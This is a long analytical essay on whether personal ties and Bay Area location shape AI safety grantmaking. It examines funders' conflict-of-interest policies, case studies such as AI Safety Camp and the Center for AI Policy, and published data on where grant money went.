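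Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted what it was looking for, largely because of the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not state whether those two had given an opinion on this point, or whether Karnofsky had a say in approving the grant.

Open Philanthropy also expected communication with OpenAI to go better because both organisations were in San Francisco and some of their staff already knew each other. This is unusually direct evidence that a funder counted location and acquaintance in a grant's favour, though both were minor reasons. The main reason was that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that a partnership would give Open Philanthropy some influence there.

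OpenAI did become that important, so people who lived with its researchers may have seen its potential early. But we can't know whether Open Philanthropy would have offered the same terms to a laboratory where nobody knew its director. OpenAI had asked only about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger deal. We also can't learn much from a grant of this size and kind about how Open Philanthropy treated a lone researcher asking for $150,000.

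### From public to internal disclosure

Five months later, in August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it also removed most of the existing ones from its website, partly because some seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important for understanding a grant. Because the funder chose which disclosures to keep, readers can't use them to estimate how common such ties were.

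Disclosure raises fair privacy concerns. Several commenters on Habryka's draft thought that publishing past relationships would deter applicants, and one suggested letting applicants keep a tie private by requesting the manager's recusal. Another commenter said that Open Philanthropy's silence made them trust its work significantly less. They added that its few large donors could presumably ask for private details, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund's donors had only what the fund published.

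Coefficient Giving's current rules keep disclosure inside the organisation, according to its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of an internal document. Each grant investigator keeps a list of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, mentees and sources of income that might overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and recommends how to handle each conflict. The investigator may only need to tell the people who approve the grant, or may have to bring in an independent reviewer or step aside. The choice depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, so the shortage of informed people that troubled Habryka still affects the outcome.

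Someone other than the grantmaker and their close colleagues therefore decides how serious a tie is. A commenter had suggested much the same to Habryka, citing the Australian civil service as a model. Officials there report possible conflicts to a senior manager, who decides what to do and keeps a record. Habryka feared that extra boards would slow the fund down and leave no one really responsible. An organisation with its own legal team can handle this step more easily.

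Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* gave examples of conflicts, such as a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, or one who investigates a grant to a friend. Since 2025, Coefficient has dropped these examples and added a passage that discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees. A board seat like Karnofsky's would now go against the organisation's general advice, although it still allows board seats under certain conditions.

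Coefficient's rules cover strong ties, but much of the advantage of being in the Bay Area would come from weak ones, so it would remain even if staff complied perfectly. Staff must disclose free tickets and paid travel to outside events, but they may attend and talk to anyone they meet there. An investigator does not have to list someone they have met a few times at a shared office, or an applicant recommended by a trusted friend.

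When an independent reviewer and an investigator with a tie both examine a grant, Coefficient could record their verdicts before they confer and see how often the investigator was more favourable, which public records can't show. A consistent gap would not prove bias, since the investigator may know more, but Coefficient could then check which verdict better predicted how the project turned out.

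### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators

SFF picks its recommenders from a small field, so some of them work for applicants. In the 2021 round, recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and voted on each one. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to that applicant. The recommender who wrote the long account of that round was barred from funding Lightcone and believed that this cost Lightcone a decent amount. Under the S-process, one enthusiastic recommender without a conflict can make up for much of the loss.

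The 2025 results for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety group in Berkeley, fit this pattern. Two of the six recommenders on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main track were MIRI's chief executive and its president, though the fund's announcement gave only their names and not their posts. The fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, with $46,000 from the main track and $1,561,000 from the separate Freedom Track. We would expect this split if the two had taken no part in the decision, but it could also have arisen if other recommenders had been generous to a colleague's organisation. Recommenders on different tracks can also talk to one another.

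Outsiders can check even this much only because both people agreed to be named. Three of the twelve recommenders that year stayed anonymous. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets Speculators, whose approval nearly every applicant needs, stay anonymous. Recommenders can encourage organisations to apply and, in rare cases, bring in an application that no Speculator has backed. The published Q&A for the round covers these powers but gives no rule on conflicts of interest, though Speculators also have separate instructions.

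In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the sister company of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), began asking past grantees and partners for their opinions of certain proposed grants. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), these organisations reviewed 30 to 35 proposals, their opinions are not binding, and SFC usually tells recommenders and Speculators only how many opinions were positive or negative. Five of the nine participating organisations are anonymous. Three of the four named ones, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received recommendations in SFF's 2025 round.

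SFC reasons, sensibly, that organisations active in the same area may notice that a project could do harm. But they may also compete with the applicant for money. An applicant could lose a grant partly because a rival gave a negative opinion in confidence, and would have no chance to reply. SFC first told its evaluators that the panel could veto grants, which its chief executive has since called a miscommunication.

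### The separation of EA Funds and Open Philanthropy

Ties between funders can matter to an applicant as much as ties between a funder and its grantees. By 2023 the heads of EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund and EA Infrastructure Fund also worked on the same team at Open Philanthropy. Their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised its leader. Over the previous year Open Philanthropy had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs and a substantial part of the two funds' budgets, though most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money had come from others.

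An applicant turned down by one of these funders could therefore deal with some of the same people at the other. Zhang's worry that closely coordinated funders repeat each other's mistakes applies more strongly when they share staff.

In 2023 EA Funds and Open Philanthropy agreed to separate. Both heads would give up their positions at EA Funds within months, and its leader would report to a different board member. Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with a temporary match of $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million per fund. EA Funds' aims included bringing more varied views into funding decisions, making small projects less dependent on a single funder, and helping people feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Some EA Funds managers had believed they should give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than either EA Funds' leader or the responsible Open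 Philanthropy grantmaker thought necessary.

This deference let one funder's views influence another's decisions without any instruction to follow them. EA Funds did not suggest that a shared employee had helped a friend, and it gave no examples of grants that the overlap had changed.

Independence left the Long-Term Future Fund with less money, at least at first. EA Funds thought the fund could usefully give away $1 million a month but expected it to have about $360,000, including the match, and warned that it would have to reject promising applications. An applicant with no ties to the funders might get a second, more independent review and still be refused for lack of money. The change also separated the organisations but not their staff's social circles.

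### Ties across the wider field

Much of the public evidence on personal ties comes from journalists and critics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field where funders, researchers and company staff often share employers, homes and relationships, especially in the Bay Area and London. The article discloses that Coefficient is the primary funder of Transformer, an outlet that covers AI.

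Its main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of another research group, whose founder went on to a senior government post in AI safety and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Each of these ties could be innocent, because experienced people in a small field move between a few employers and many couples meet through work.

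Transformer also claims that almost any AI safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. It gives no figures, so the claim is best read as an informed impression. The article's main concern is that funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings may mistake agreement for truth. One safety researcher it quotes attributes the recent popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. If that is right, close ties can steer money towards a topic, and a distant researcher working on a different topic loses out even if no grantmaker favours a friend.

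The article's sources said people generally handle these ties in good faith. Because the outlet depends on Coefficient's funding, its account of the ties is more credible than this reassurance. The sources could also speak only about conduct they had seen, and an applicant who lost a grant to a grantmaker's friend would rarely find out.

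## What applicants and organisers outside the Bay Area report

Public complaints about location come mostly from rejected applicants, since those who win grants have little reason to write about them. Rejected applicants know their own projects well but seldom learn why funders turned them down. Their accounts can therefore show how a rejection looked to the applicant, but not how often distance was the reason.

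### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is an online programme in which teams of newcomers spend three months on a research project, often alongside a degree or a job. Its organisers say they serve researchers outside the Bay Area and London. The camp hosted 251 people in its first eight editions, according to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers' appeal for money to run the tenth. By the time of the appeal, the camp had run out of money. In June 2023 the organisers froze a year's salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator left. They also set aside $255,000 in case the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022, reclaimed its earlier grants to the camp. Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors ran the ninth edition unpaid, then asked for $58,000 for a minimal tenth edition or $313,000 for a full one.

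AI Safety Camp's organisers relied on small donations. Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* lists $65,500 raised on Manifund for the tenth edition, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in Speculation Grants from SFF, which gave no main grant. For the eleventh edition, the organisers sought $40,000 to help pay two organisers to run 25 projects, $70,000 to add a third organiser, or $300,000 to cover stipends as well. The appeal raised $45,115, which left nothing for stipends. The organisers would have paid these first to research leads and then to team members in low-income countries.

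In the appeal for the tenth edition, the organisers partly blamed their funding shortage on having spent little time networking or explaining their views to funders. They also reported that the same person had evaluated them for both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, so one busy evaluator's doubts had counted twice.

But the funders knew the camp, and some of them had specific objections to it. Ellen co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands, though he writes on his Manifund profile that he no longer considers himself part of the movement. Both founders of Apollo Research, a leading group that tests AI models, are alumni of the camp. Projects that began there later received $1.4 million in grants, some of it from SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy.

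Habryka, who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps. But the newer format relied more on project leads, and he found almost all of them and their research plans unpromising. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, then recommended against any grant. Linsefors replied that the camp accepts every project that meets a minimum standard, and that it recruits leads through an open application to find people nobody has heard of. An evaluator who judges programmes by their project leads will tend to mark down one that exists to let unknown people lead, though Habryka may still have been right about the plans. Another sceptic thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing. The camp's defenders cited an estimate that it produced a new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000, but the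 sceptic pointed out that the camp had commissioned that evaluation.

Politics also affected funding for AI Safety Camp, where Ellen coordinates the projects that aim to stop or pause AI development. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave the camp's eleventh edition $1,000 but hesitated to give more, partly because he disliked the polarisation he thought the stop/pause agenda caused, and because he might even favour reaching advanced AI sooner. Ellen answered that the camp hosted about five such projects a year and roughly five times as many others. According to AI Safety Camp, the number of stop/pause projects has since doubled to ten. A researcher in Berkeley with Ellen's views would have met the same objection.

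By the time of the *Funding case AI Safety Camp* appeal, Ellen had made only one brief request to Open Philanthropy, in early 2023, to replace the FTX money, and it had declined. He believed that its programmes favoured university courses and highly selected young people. He had also heard that another training organisation had to take up research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, which he was not prepared to do. He added that he had criticised the funder online for supporting AI companies, and he imagined it had not liked this.

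The camp's biggest recent funding success seems to have come from people who already knew it. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $200,000, of which $110,000 depended on matching donations. The six recommenders on its main track gave nothing, and the whole sum came from the three on the Freedom Track. Both named recommenders on that track had praised the camp in public before the round. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, had ranked it first among programmes that bring new people into the field. Nell Watson had brought projects to it over several years and donated $200. SFF does not publish what each recommender gave, so the money may have come from the anonymous third. Even so, the camp had complained of lacking contacts but seems to have been helped by two, and it did not need to meet either of them in Berkeley.

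The camp then used the matching money to appeal to small donors again. In Manifund's *12th edition of AI Safety Camp*, it offered to double their gifts until 31 March 2026 and asked for $126,000 to cover basic costs, or $180,000 to plan further ahead.

### The Center for AI Policy's refusals

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that lobbied the US Congress, stopped work in 2025 when it could no longer pay its staff. Open Philanthropy, Longview, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic Ventures had all declined to fund it. That year, its head concluded a seven-part series on the EA Forum by arguing that none of these five funders judges proposals by written scoring criteria. He had an obvious interest in the question, but he sent the funders a draft a week before publication, and he says the corrections he received did not change his main point.

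He compares AI safety grantmaking with his earlier job, in which he spent five years running competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 US counties. A rehousing project there could earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and the results were public. He thinks that without such a scheme, grantmakers drift towards projects that appeal to them. He also suggests that they may have warm relationships with some of the researchers they fund, which could subtly bias them.

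He hedges that last suggestion and names no grant that went to a friend. Most of his case concerns professional background. He looked up the staff who handled AI safety grants at the five funders and found no one with grantmaking experience outside effective altruism. He also counted four academic-style thinkers among them for every political advocate, and argued that the academic-style thinkers will be more comfortable funding research than lobbying. If he is right, this would disadvantage a lobbyist in Oakland as much as one in Lagos. His own group worked in Washington, where Open Philanthropy had one of its main offices.

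Knowing a grantmaker did not help this applicant either. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had worked at the Center for AI Policy until February 2024, but still thought that political advocacy was unpromising and that the group was not getting the results he wanted. An SFF recommender, who was not a Washington insider, wrote of "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". A referral can therefore hurt an applicant as well as help one, and this applicant could not answer the people consulted because he did not know who they were.

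Open Philanthropy gave the most detailed reasons. In its email, it praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and judged that its lobbying record did not meet the especially high bar for organisations of this legal type, which have few donors because their tax treatment is less favourable. Longview wrote that it had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter, and Macroscopic Ventures gave no reason. When the group's head later emailed one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, offering to meet on a trip to California, the email went to a spam folder and nobody noticed for months.

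The funders' replies to him vary in quality. One grantmaker feared that published targets would invite gaming, such as groups scheduling hundreds of pointless meetings if meetings earn points. He answered that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and could override a misleading total if they explained why. A Long-Term Future Fund manager wrongly told him that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, though he could link to several foundations' scoring sheets. The same manager made a better point, that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles. A single scoring sheet might remove the chance that one unusual evaluator backs an unusual project, as one did with AI Safety Camp at SFF.

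Habryka wrote that very few qualified people want to make grants full time, so a fund spends many hours assessing a recruit who then works a quarter of the week. The series' author calculated that one-twentieth of a typical foundation's overhead would give Open Philanthropy at least $600,000 a year to spend on criteria.

Written criteria could help applicants far away if they gave points for work that someone in Jakarta with no contacts in the field could document, such as teaching a course or getting a bill amended. If they gave points for endorsements by respected people in the field, they would make the advantage of having contacts an official rule.

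### Applicants in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe

An essay posted on the EA Forum in May 2026 describes practitioners in Lagos, Nairobi, Jakarta, São Paulo and elsewhere who draft AI governance frameworks and run training without salaries. Its author argues that funders too often ask "can we verify this person through channels we already trust?" instead of asking whether the person does valuable work. The author does not allege deliberate exclusion, and proposes that funders assess the work itself and send scouts to regions they know little about.

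This fairly describes the vetting problem that grantmakers themselves report, but it is more argument than testimony. The author names no applicant, application or sum, so readers cannot check whether the people in question applied or what happened to them.

In one better-documented case, a practitioner asked on Manifund for travel money to attend a summer school in Prague. The practitioner had advised the Philippine Congress on early AI legislation in 2024 and now helps to run a training programme, some of whose fellows were helping to draft Philippine AI bills. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation outside the AI safety field, was already paying for the practitioner's trip to meetings in Geneva just before the summer school. A person may therefore pass a mainstream funder's checks and still need to ask strangers online for money to attend an AI safety event.

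More than 1,000 people applied for a research fellowship that AI Safety South Africa set up with the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. The applicants included African researchers with papers at leading machine-learning conferences. The foundation supplied the research direction and mentors, but the organisers were still looking for donors to pay for individual fellows. The number of applicants does not show how many were good enough, but it is good evidence of interest on the continent.

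Some distant groups have won large grants. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $369,000 for the ILINA Program, which supports African researchers from Nairobi, and $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Both received most of their money from recommenders on the main track and from the average of all the recommenders' judgements, so unlike AI Safety Camp, neither depended on a single small track. ILINA had also received $210,000 in Speculation Grants before the round finished. These grants show that distant groups can win a trusted person's support, but because almost every applicant needs a Speculator's approval, they don't show that such groups can succeed without it.

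In 2023, an organiser of Condor Camp, which looks for talented Brazilian students to work on catastrophic risks, described a different disadvantage. Funders became slower and more cautious after FTX collapsed, and the organiser believed that experimental projects suffered most, including many in poorer countries. Young people there more often contribute to their family's bills and feel they have few chances to get a career right. Some had moved on before the money arrived months later. A delay may therefore end a project in Brazil when an applicant with savings could wait, even if the funder treats both applications identically.

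Yet the same organiser wanted funders to keep a high bar for new projects in these countries, because clumsy outreach could put officials and academics off the subject for years. Professors in Brazil, India and Mexico had already warned students that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult. The organiser advised people to start with small study groups and seek early feedback from experienced people, but noted that the habit of asking for it comes less easily outside the field's hubs. The advice is sensible, but it favours people who already know someone experienced to ask.

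Suitable researchers in Eastern Europe may be missing out on funding because they never apply. One commenter, who was considering opening research hubs outside the expensive cities, said that $150,000 a year would pay for three leading professors from the region. Another replied that a top professor who asked for $50,000 a year to work on AI safety would almost certainly get it, but that such people don't apply. The first commenter agreed that many suitable researchers there had never heard of the problems or the salaries on offer. Neither gave an example of a professor who had applied.

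The belief that insiders win grants more easily may deter other applicants. One commenter, who hoped to find money for a professor, had this impression of effective altruism and expected trouble because the professor knew nobody else in the movement. If many people share this belief, those without connections will stay away even from a funder that treats them fairly. That could help explain why, as Habryka said in 2019, his team had second-degree connections to most applications.

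### When each funder waits for another

Most small projects cannot rely on one application, so they approach several funders. Some organisers have tried to make this easier with a joint application, where one form goes to many donors. The organiser of one such scheme claimed at its launch, without giving figures, that getting funded was much harder outside the Bay Area and London. A commenter asked why the applicants weren't already getting money elsewhere. The commenter had heard from big funders that everything in AI safety that deserved funding already had it.

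Another commenter in the discussion had heard that this question was the problem. According to the commenter, every funder asks a new project why the others have not already funded it. Founders who know people at the big funders can explain, or already have a grant, but those without contacts have no good answer, so they never get a first grant and the next funder asks the same thing. This was hearsay, though someone had asked the question a few lines earlier in the same discussion.

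The funder's suspicion is reasonable for applicants whom another funder has examined and turned down, but mistaken for those who were never examined. Zhang's hypothetical funder picked 40 good projects and 10 bad ones from a pool of 100, so a second funder should be wary of the rest, assuming the first examined all 100. Suppose instead that the 100 applicants, half of them good, are newcomers and the first funder only has time to examine 20, chosen without regard to quality. If it judges those 20 just as well, it funds 8 good projects and 2 bad ones. That leaves 42 good and 48 bad, so 47% of the unfunded newcomers are good, almost the same share as in the original pool.

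A lack of earlier grants should therefore count heavily against a well-known applicant and hardly at all against an unknown one. A funder that is equally suspicious of both will turn away many good newcomers. It would learn more by asking who has investigated the project and what they concluded, but applicants who received a form letter can't answer those questions.

A refusal is also weaker evidence of low quality when money is short. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of grants above its bar because they did not know how much money they would have. In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a reader reported talking to an applicant who had not known about this, and who would therefore have given the wrong impression to another funder who asked why the fund had not paid. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits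 Post 2025*, recalls struggling to find worthy applications as an SFF recommender in 2021, whereas by 2025 there were more good ones than SFF could support.

Doubt can spread among donors even when an applicant is well known, as it did with AI Safety Camp. Chen wrote that he knew neither the organisers nor many participants, mostly relied on what he had read online, and was confused about why other donors were not keener. A second donor called their lack of enthusiasm a major question mark and pledged $500 on condition that others together pledged about 30 times as much. Manifund allows such conditional pledges, which let cautious donors commit together instead of waiting for one another. Another donor, Lucius Bushnaq, gave $5,500 and was inclined to ignore the usual funders' position. He had attended the camp, credited it with his career at Apollo Research, and thought those funders had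 been wrong about it repeatedly. He knew the camp better than a stranger would, but he also had reason to be grateful to it.

### Think tanks that avoid American money

In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Benjamin Todd listed many non-US think tanks among the groups that Good Ventures, the largest funder, was not funding, or not fully funding, in December 2024. Todd, who had just served as an SFF recommender, wrote that this was because these think tanks do not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. He thought there were probably more than 20 of them by then.

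Todd's claim is plausible, since a think tank that advises the French or Indian government on AI could lose credibility if its critics found that an American billionaire funded it. Todd did not name the think tanks that had said so, and some of them may also have sought American money and failed to get it. But if he is right, neither close friends at Coefficient nor a Coefficient office in their own city would solve their problem. He suggested that donors outside the US fund AI governance groups in their own countries, and mentioned opportunities in China that only Chinese citizens can fund.

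Todd also thought that Open Philanthropy's staff were so busy that they could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, individuals, and anyone who needed a quick decision. He wanted smaller donors to find them first and pass the successful ones on. Newcomers in Oakland face this problem too, though they have more chances to meet donors.

Some of the best-connected groups in Berkeley had also lost funding. According to Todd, Good Ventures had recently stopped funding the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear thinking and AI risk that includes Lightcone, LessWrong and MIRI. He guessed that groups in the categories Good Ventures avoided could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that they had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round. The Berkeley groups then needed more from the remaining funders, including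 SFF. When SFF gave AI Safety Camp no main grant, it mentioned in its feedback that about 100 projects had applied and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy withdrew from the rationality community.

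## Where the grant money went

In 2019 an anonymous author on the EA Forum went through the records of three grant programmes that funded "community building", a loose label for local effective altruism groups, the organisations that support them and some research. The author told readers to assume that at least one programme had turned them down, so they had a motive to find fault, but they published their categories and calculations for others to check. By their count, 85% of the money went to European projects, and just over half went to people or projects with close ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London.

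These programmes came from the Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds. They were not AI safety programmes, but EA Funds also housed the Long-Term Future Fund. The programmes' grantmakers worked in different cities, which allows a rough comparison.

| Programme | Where its grantmakers worked | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| Community Building Grants, about $1.4 million to pay staff of local groups | Oxford | 89.5% of funded staff in Europe, including 24% in Oxford, Cambridge or London |
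| EA Grants, 2017 round, about $310,000 for community projects | Mostly the Bay Area | 56% to Bay Area rationality projects, 27% to philosophy projects connected to Oxford |
| EA Meta Fund, about $2 million | From October 2018, four managers in London and one in Hong Kong | Mostly Oxford, Cambridge and London; without the largest organisations, 24% outside Europe |

Each programme gave more money to recipients on its grantmakers' side of the Atlantic than to those on the other side. This is weak evidence of a local preference, because the programmes had different aims. For example, the rationality community developed around Berkeley, so a grantmaker in Melbourne who liked rationality projects would also have sent money there.

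The money did not always go to the grantmakers' own city either. Geneva had 15.3% of the staff paid by Community Building Grants and Oxford had 12.2%, while all the groups outside Europe together had 10.5%.

### A referral round larger than the open one

The 2017 round of EA Grants was open to anyone for three weeks. It drew 722 applications and gave out about $480,000, including the $310,000 for community projects. The staff felt unqualified to judge many of the proposals and turned most of those down. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran another round, by referral only. That round made 22 grants worth about $850,000, nearly 80% more than the open round, although the Centre had described it as smaller.

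The Centre named only a few of the recipients. From those, the author inferred that the round had relied heavily on contacts in Oxford, and less on contacts elsewhere in the UK and in the Bay Area. The person who ran the round replied that they had been living in Fort Worth, Texas. They accepted that their network probably had some geographic bias, but thought the reasons were more complicated than where they lived. A grantmaker's contacts can therefore be concentrated far from where the grantmaker lives.

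### How the author assigned grants to places

Many grantees had lived in several places, so the results depend on how the author sorted them. Anyone with strong present or past ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London went into that group, even if they now lived elsewhere. The Bay Area group included only people with ties to the Bay Area and none to Europe. A grant for an Oxford graduate to study at Harvard counted as Oxford money. This rule makes sense for a study of personal networks, but it raises the European figure and lowers the Bay Area figure.

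The careers organisation 80,000 Hours received about $500,000 from the Meta Fund and was counted as European, although it had been in the Bay Area from November 2016 to April 2019. The three programmes in the table gave out roughly $3.8 million, so counting 80,000 Hours as a Bay Area organisation would cut Europe's share from 85% to about 72%.

A recipient's address may also be a poor guide to whom a grant helps. Nearly a quarter of the EA Grants community money went to a former director of strategy at the Centre's US branch. The recipient replied that the grant had paid for new websites for LessWrong and the EA Forum, which people use from anywhere. They also said the Bay Area's local community had received very little investment in recent years, despite being one of the largest. Another commenter thought some Bay Area projects got money from sources that a count of three programmes would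 miss, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and informal gifts from local donors.

### The reply from the Centre for Effective Altruism

The Centre's managing director agreed that the closed rounds of EA Grants had relied too much on the grantmakers' own networks, which clustered in a few places. She also reported feedback that groups far from the Bay Area, London and Oxford found it harder to connect with the Centre. But she thought some concentration was legitimate, because people, organisations and the strongest local groups were concentrated too.

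Her comparison with the locations of local groups only partly supports this. In a 2019 survey of 146 local groups, 53% were in Europe, 25% in the US and Canada, 10% in Australia and New Zealand, 7% in Asia, 3% in Africa and 2% in Latin America. Another commenter pointed out that European groups were larger, with 62% of the people who had engaged with a group and 72% of new attendees. Even 72% is well below Europe's 89.5% share of the staff.

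The Centre then gave something that funders hardly ever publish, the share of Community Building Grants applications it had accepted from each region.

| Region of applicant | Applications accepted |
|---|---|
| UK | 80% |
| Rest of Europe | 60% |
| Bay Area | 50% |
| US outside the Bay Area | 80% |
| Rest of the world | 65–70% |

Applicants from Ohio did as well as those from London, and Bay Area applicants did worst. The analyst accepted this, but concluded that if acceptance rates were similar, Europe's lead must have come mainly from the number of European applicants. The Centre added that European groups tended to ask for more money, because national organisations with several staff were more common in Europe.

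The reason so many Europeans applied is less clear. The Centre had announced the first round with one post on the EA Forum and one in a Facebook group for organisers. A well-connected person in the Bay Area mentioned it to about three people there, and none had heard of it. The announcement of the next round gave a budget cap of $150,000, but the Centre awarded $463,000. It later said that the cap applied only to new grants, not renewals, and admitted that applicants could have misread this. The head of the programme guessed that his own encouragement had led to fewer than five applications, and said the Centre did not know why the rest came from where they did.

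He also estimated that he had talked with half of the applicants for at least about ten minutes before they applied. The programme accepted 70% of those applicants and 50% of the others. This is one of the few direct comparisons of known and unknown applicants to any funder in this network, but the Centre did not say how many people applied. If there were 40, the programme accepted 14 of the 20 he had talked with and 10 of the other 20, and chance could easily produce a difference of four people. The Centre suggested that people who had talked to him understood the programme better and knew whether they were a good fit. If so, contact has a real benefit, but a phone call could provide it too.

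A manager of the Meta Fund looked through the past year's early-stage grants and found that most had gone to people the team first met through its funding processes. He thought the fund already had a slightly lower bar for distant projects. If he was right, the fund's money stayed near London even though distance slightly helped applicants. EA Funds had asked two people in the Bay Area to join the committee, but neither could.

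### The 2023 argument about Open Philanthropy

Four years later, critics made a similar complaint about AI safety itself, this time concerning the Bay Area. An EA Forum post inviting criticism of Open Philanthropy began with funding for technical alignment, which is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its author listed organisations that had received substantial funding in the previous two years and pointed out that all were in the Bay Area. The author concluded that close or intimate ties to Open Philanthropy's staff greatly improved an applicant's chances and seemed "almost necessary", and that living in the Bay Area was a must.

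The critic did not blame individuals, but argued that grantmakers end up trusting only the people closest to them because nobody knows how to solve alignment. And because one funder had so much of the money, one of its grantmakers could block a project that a highly respected researcher thought extremely valuable. The critic wanted a larger pool of regrantors. A smaller proposal was for Open Philanthropy to publish, for each field, the share of its money that went to organisations whose leaders had current or past intimate relationships with its grantmakers.

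One commenter objected that the list looked complete but was not, and posted Open Philanthropy's public grants of $1 million or more for technical AI safety in 2021 and 2022.

| Recipient | Amount | In the Bay Area? |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, two grants | $20.1 million | Yes |
| Professors at many universities | $14.4 million | Some, unknown share |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley | $11.3 million | Yes |
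| Aleksander Madry, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $1.4 million | No |
| Hofvarpnir Studios | $1.4 million | Commenter gave no location |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for work with CHAI | $1.1 million | Yes |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for the training programme SERI MATS | $1.0 million | Yes |
| **Total** | **$50.7 million** | **At least $33.5 million, or 66%** |

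The Bay Area's true share is higher, because some of the $14.4 million surely went to professors at Berkeley or Stanford. If a fifth of it did, the share would be 72%. Adding Hofvarpnir Studios would raise it by almost three more percentage points.

About two thirds or more of the money in large technical grants went to the Bay Area, but recipients did not have to live there. Madry works in Massachusetts, and the professors were spread over many universities. The Bay Area's share also depends heavily on Redwood, which received 40% of all the money. Without Redwood, the minimum share falls to 44%. The share would also change if the commenter had included grants below $1 million, where an independent researcher in another country would appear, or AI governance, much of which happens in Washington, London and Oxford.

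The same commenter noted that the Alignment Research Center, a well-known Berkeley group, had received only $265,000. Readers also argued over whether Anthropic belonged in the discussion. There was no public record of a grant to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, but one reader found a report that Dustin Moskovitz had joined Anthropic's $124 million investment round, led by Jaan Tallinn. Lists of grants do not include investments like this.

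### Friends, colleagues and partners in Berkeley

The commenter who corrected the list had spent time in Berkeley and thought the critic had the story backwards. People who care about AI safety move there because others in the field are there, and because working near colleagues is supposed to make them more productive. Those who have been there longest tend to lead research groups or become grantmakers. People in the field share offices, parties and friends, and many work so much that they rarely see anyone else, so some end up dating a grantmaker.

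In the commenter's account, the move to Berkeley led to both the ties and the grants. The commenter did not think this made the ties harmless, and called it an open question whether so many AI safety groups should be so close together. But they thought a rule against funding organisations with such ties would be burdensome, since nearly everyone in some grantmakers' social circles receives the funder's money. The commenter also doubted that regrantors would help, because Open Philanthropy would probably choose people it already funded. Another reader asked whether the funder had considered leaving the Bay Area, and whether this would make its decisions less biased or just less informed.

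Another reply suggested that working on alignment might be a confounder, because it both brings people into contact with Open Philanthropy's staff and makes them eligible for its grants.

The point is sound, but it does not fully answer the critic, who was comparing alignment researchers in Berkeley with those in London. Both groups work on alignment, so that alone can't explain why the Berkeley researchers did better. Perhaps the most committed people move to Berkeley, or organisations there are older and can use larger sums, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence for either explanation.

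The critic's stronger claim, that close ties were almost necessary, is even harder to check, because the list contains names and amounts but not who knew whom.

### What the newer databases can and cannot tell us

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety grants by location since the grants of 2021 and 2022, though the records are now much better.

Manifund's Trace is the broadest of them, with more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, worth $2.8 billion, going back to 2003. Users can look up an organisation, see what a funder has paid for or break the money down by cause, but the announcement of Trace mentions no breakdown by place. Manifund warns that it used AI for most of the cause labelling and estimated totals for funders that don't report their donations. These estimates can be large. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to funders last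 updated on 1 November, Trace puts the all-time giving of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund at $47 million but itemises only 9% of it, so nobody can map the other 91% by location.

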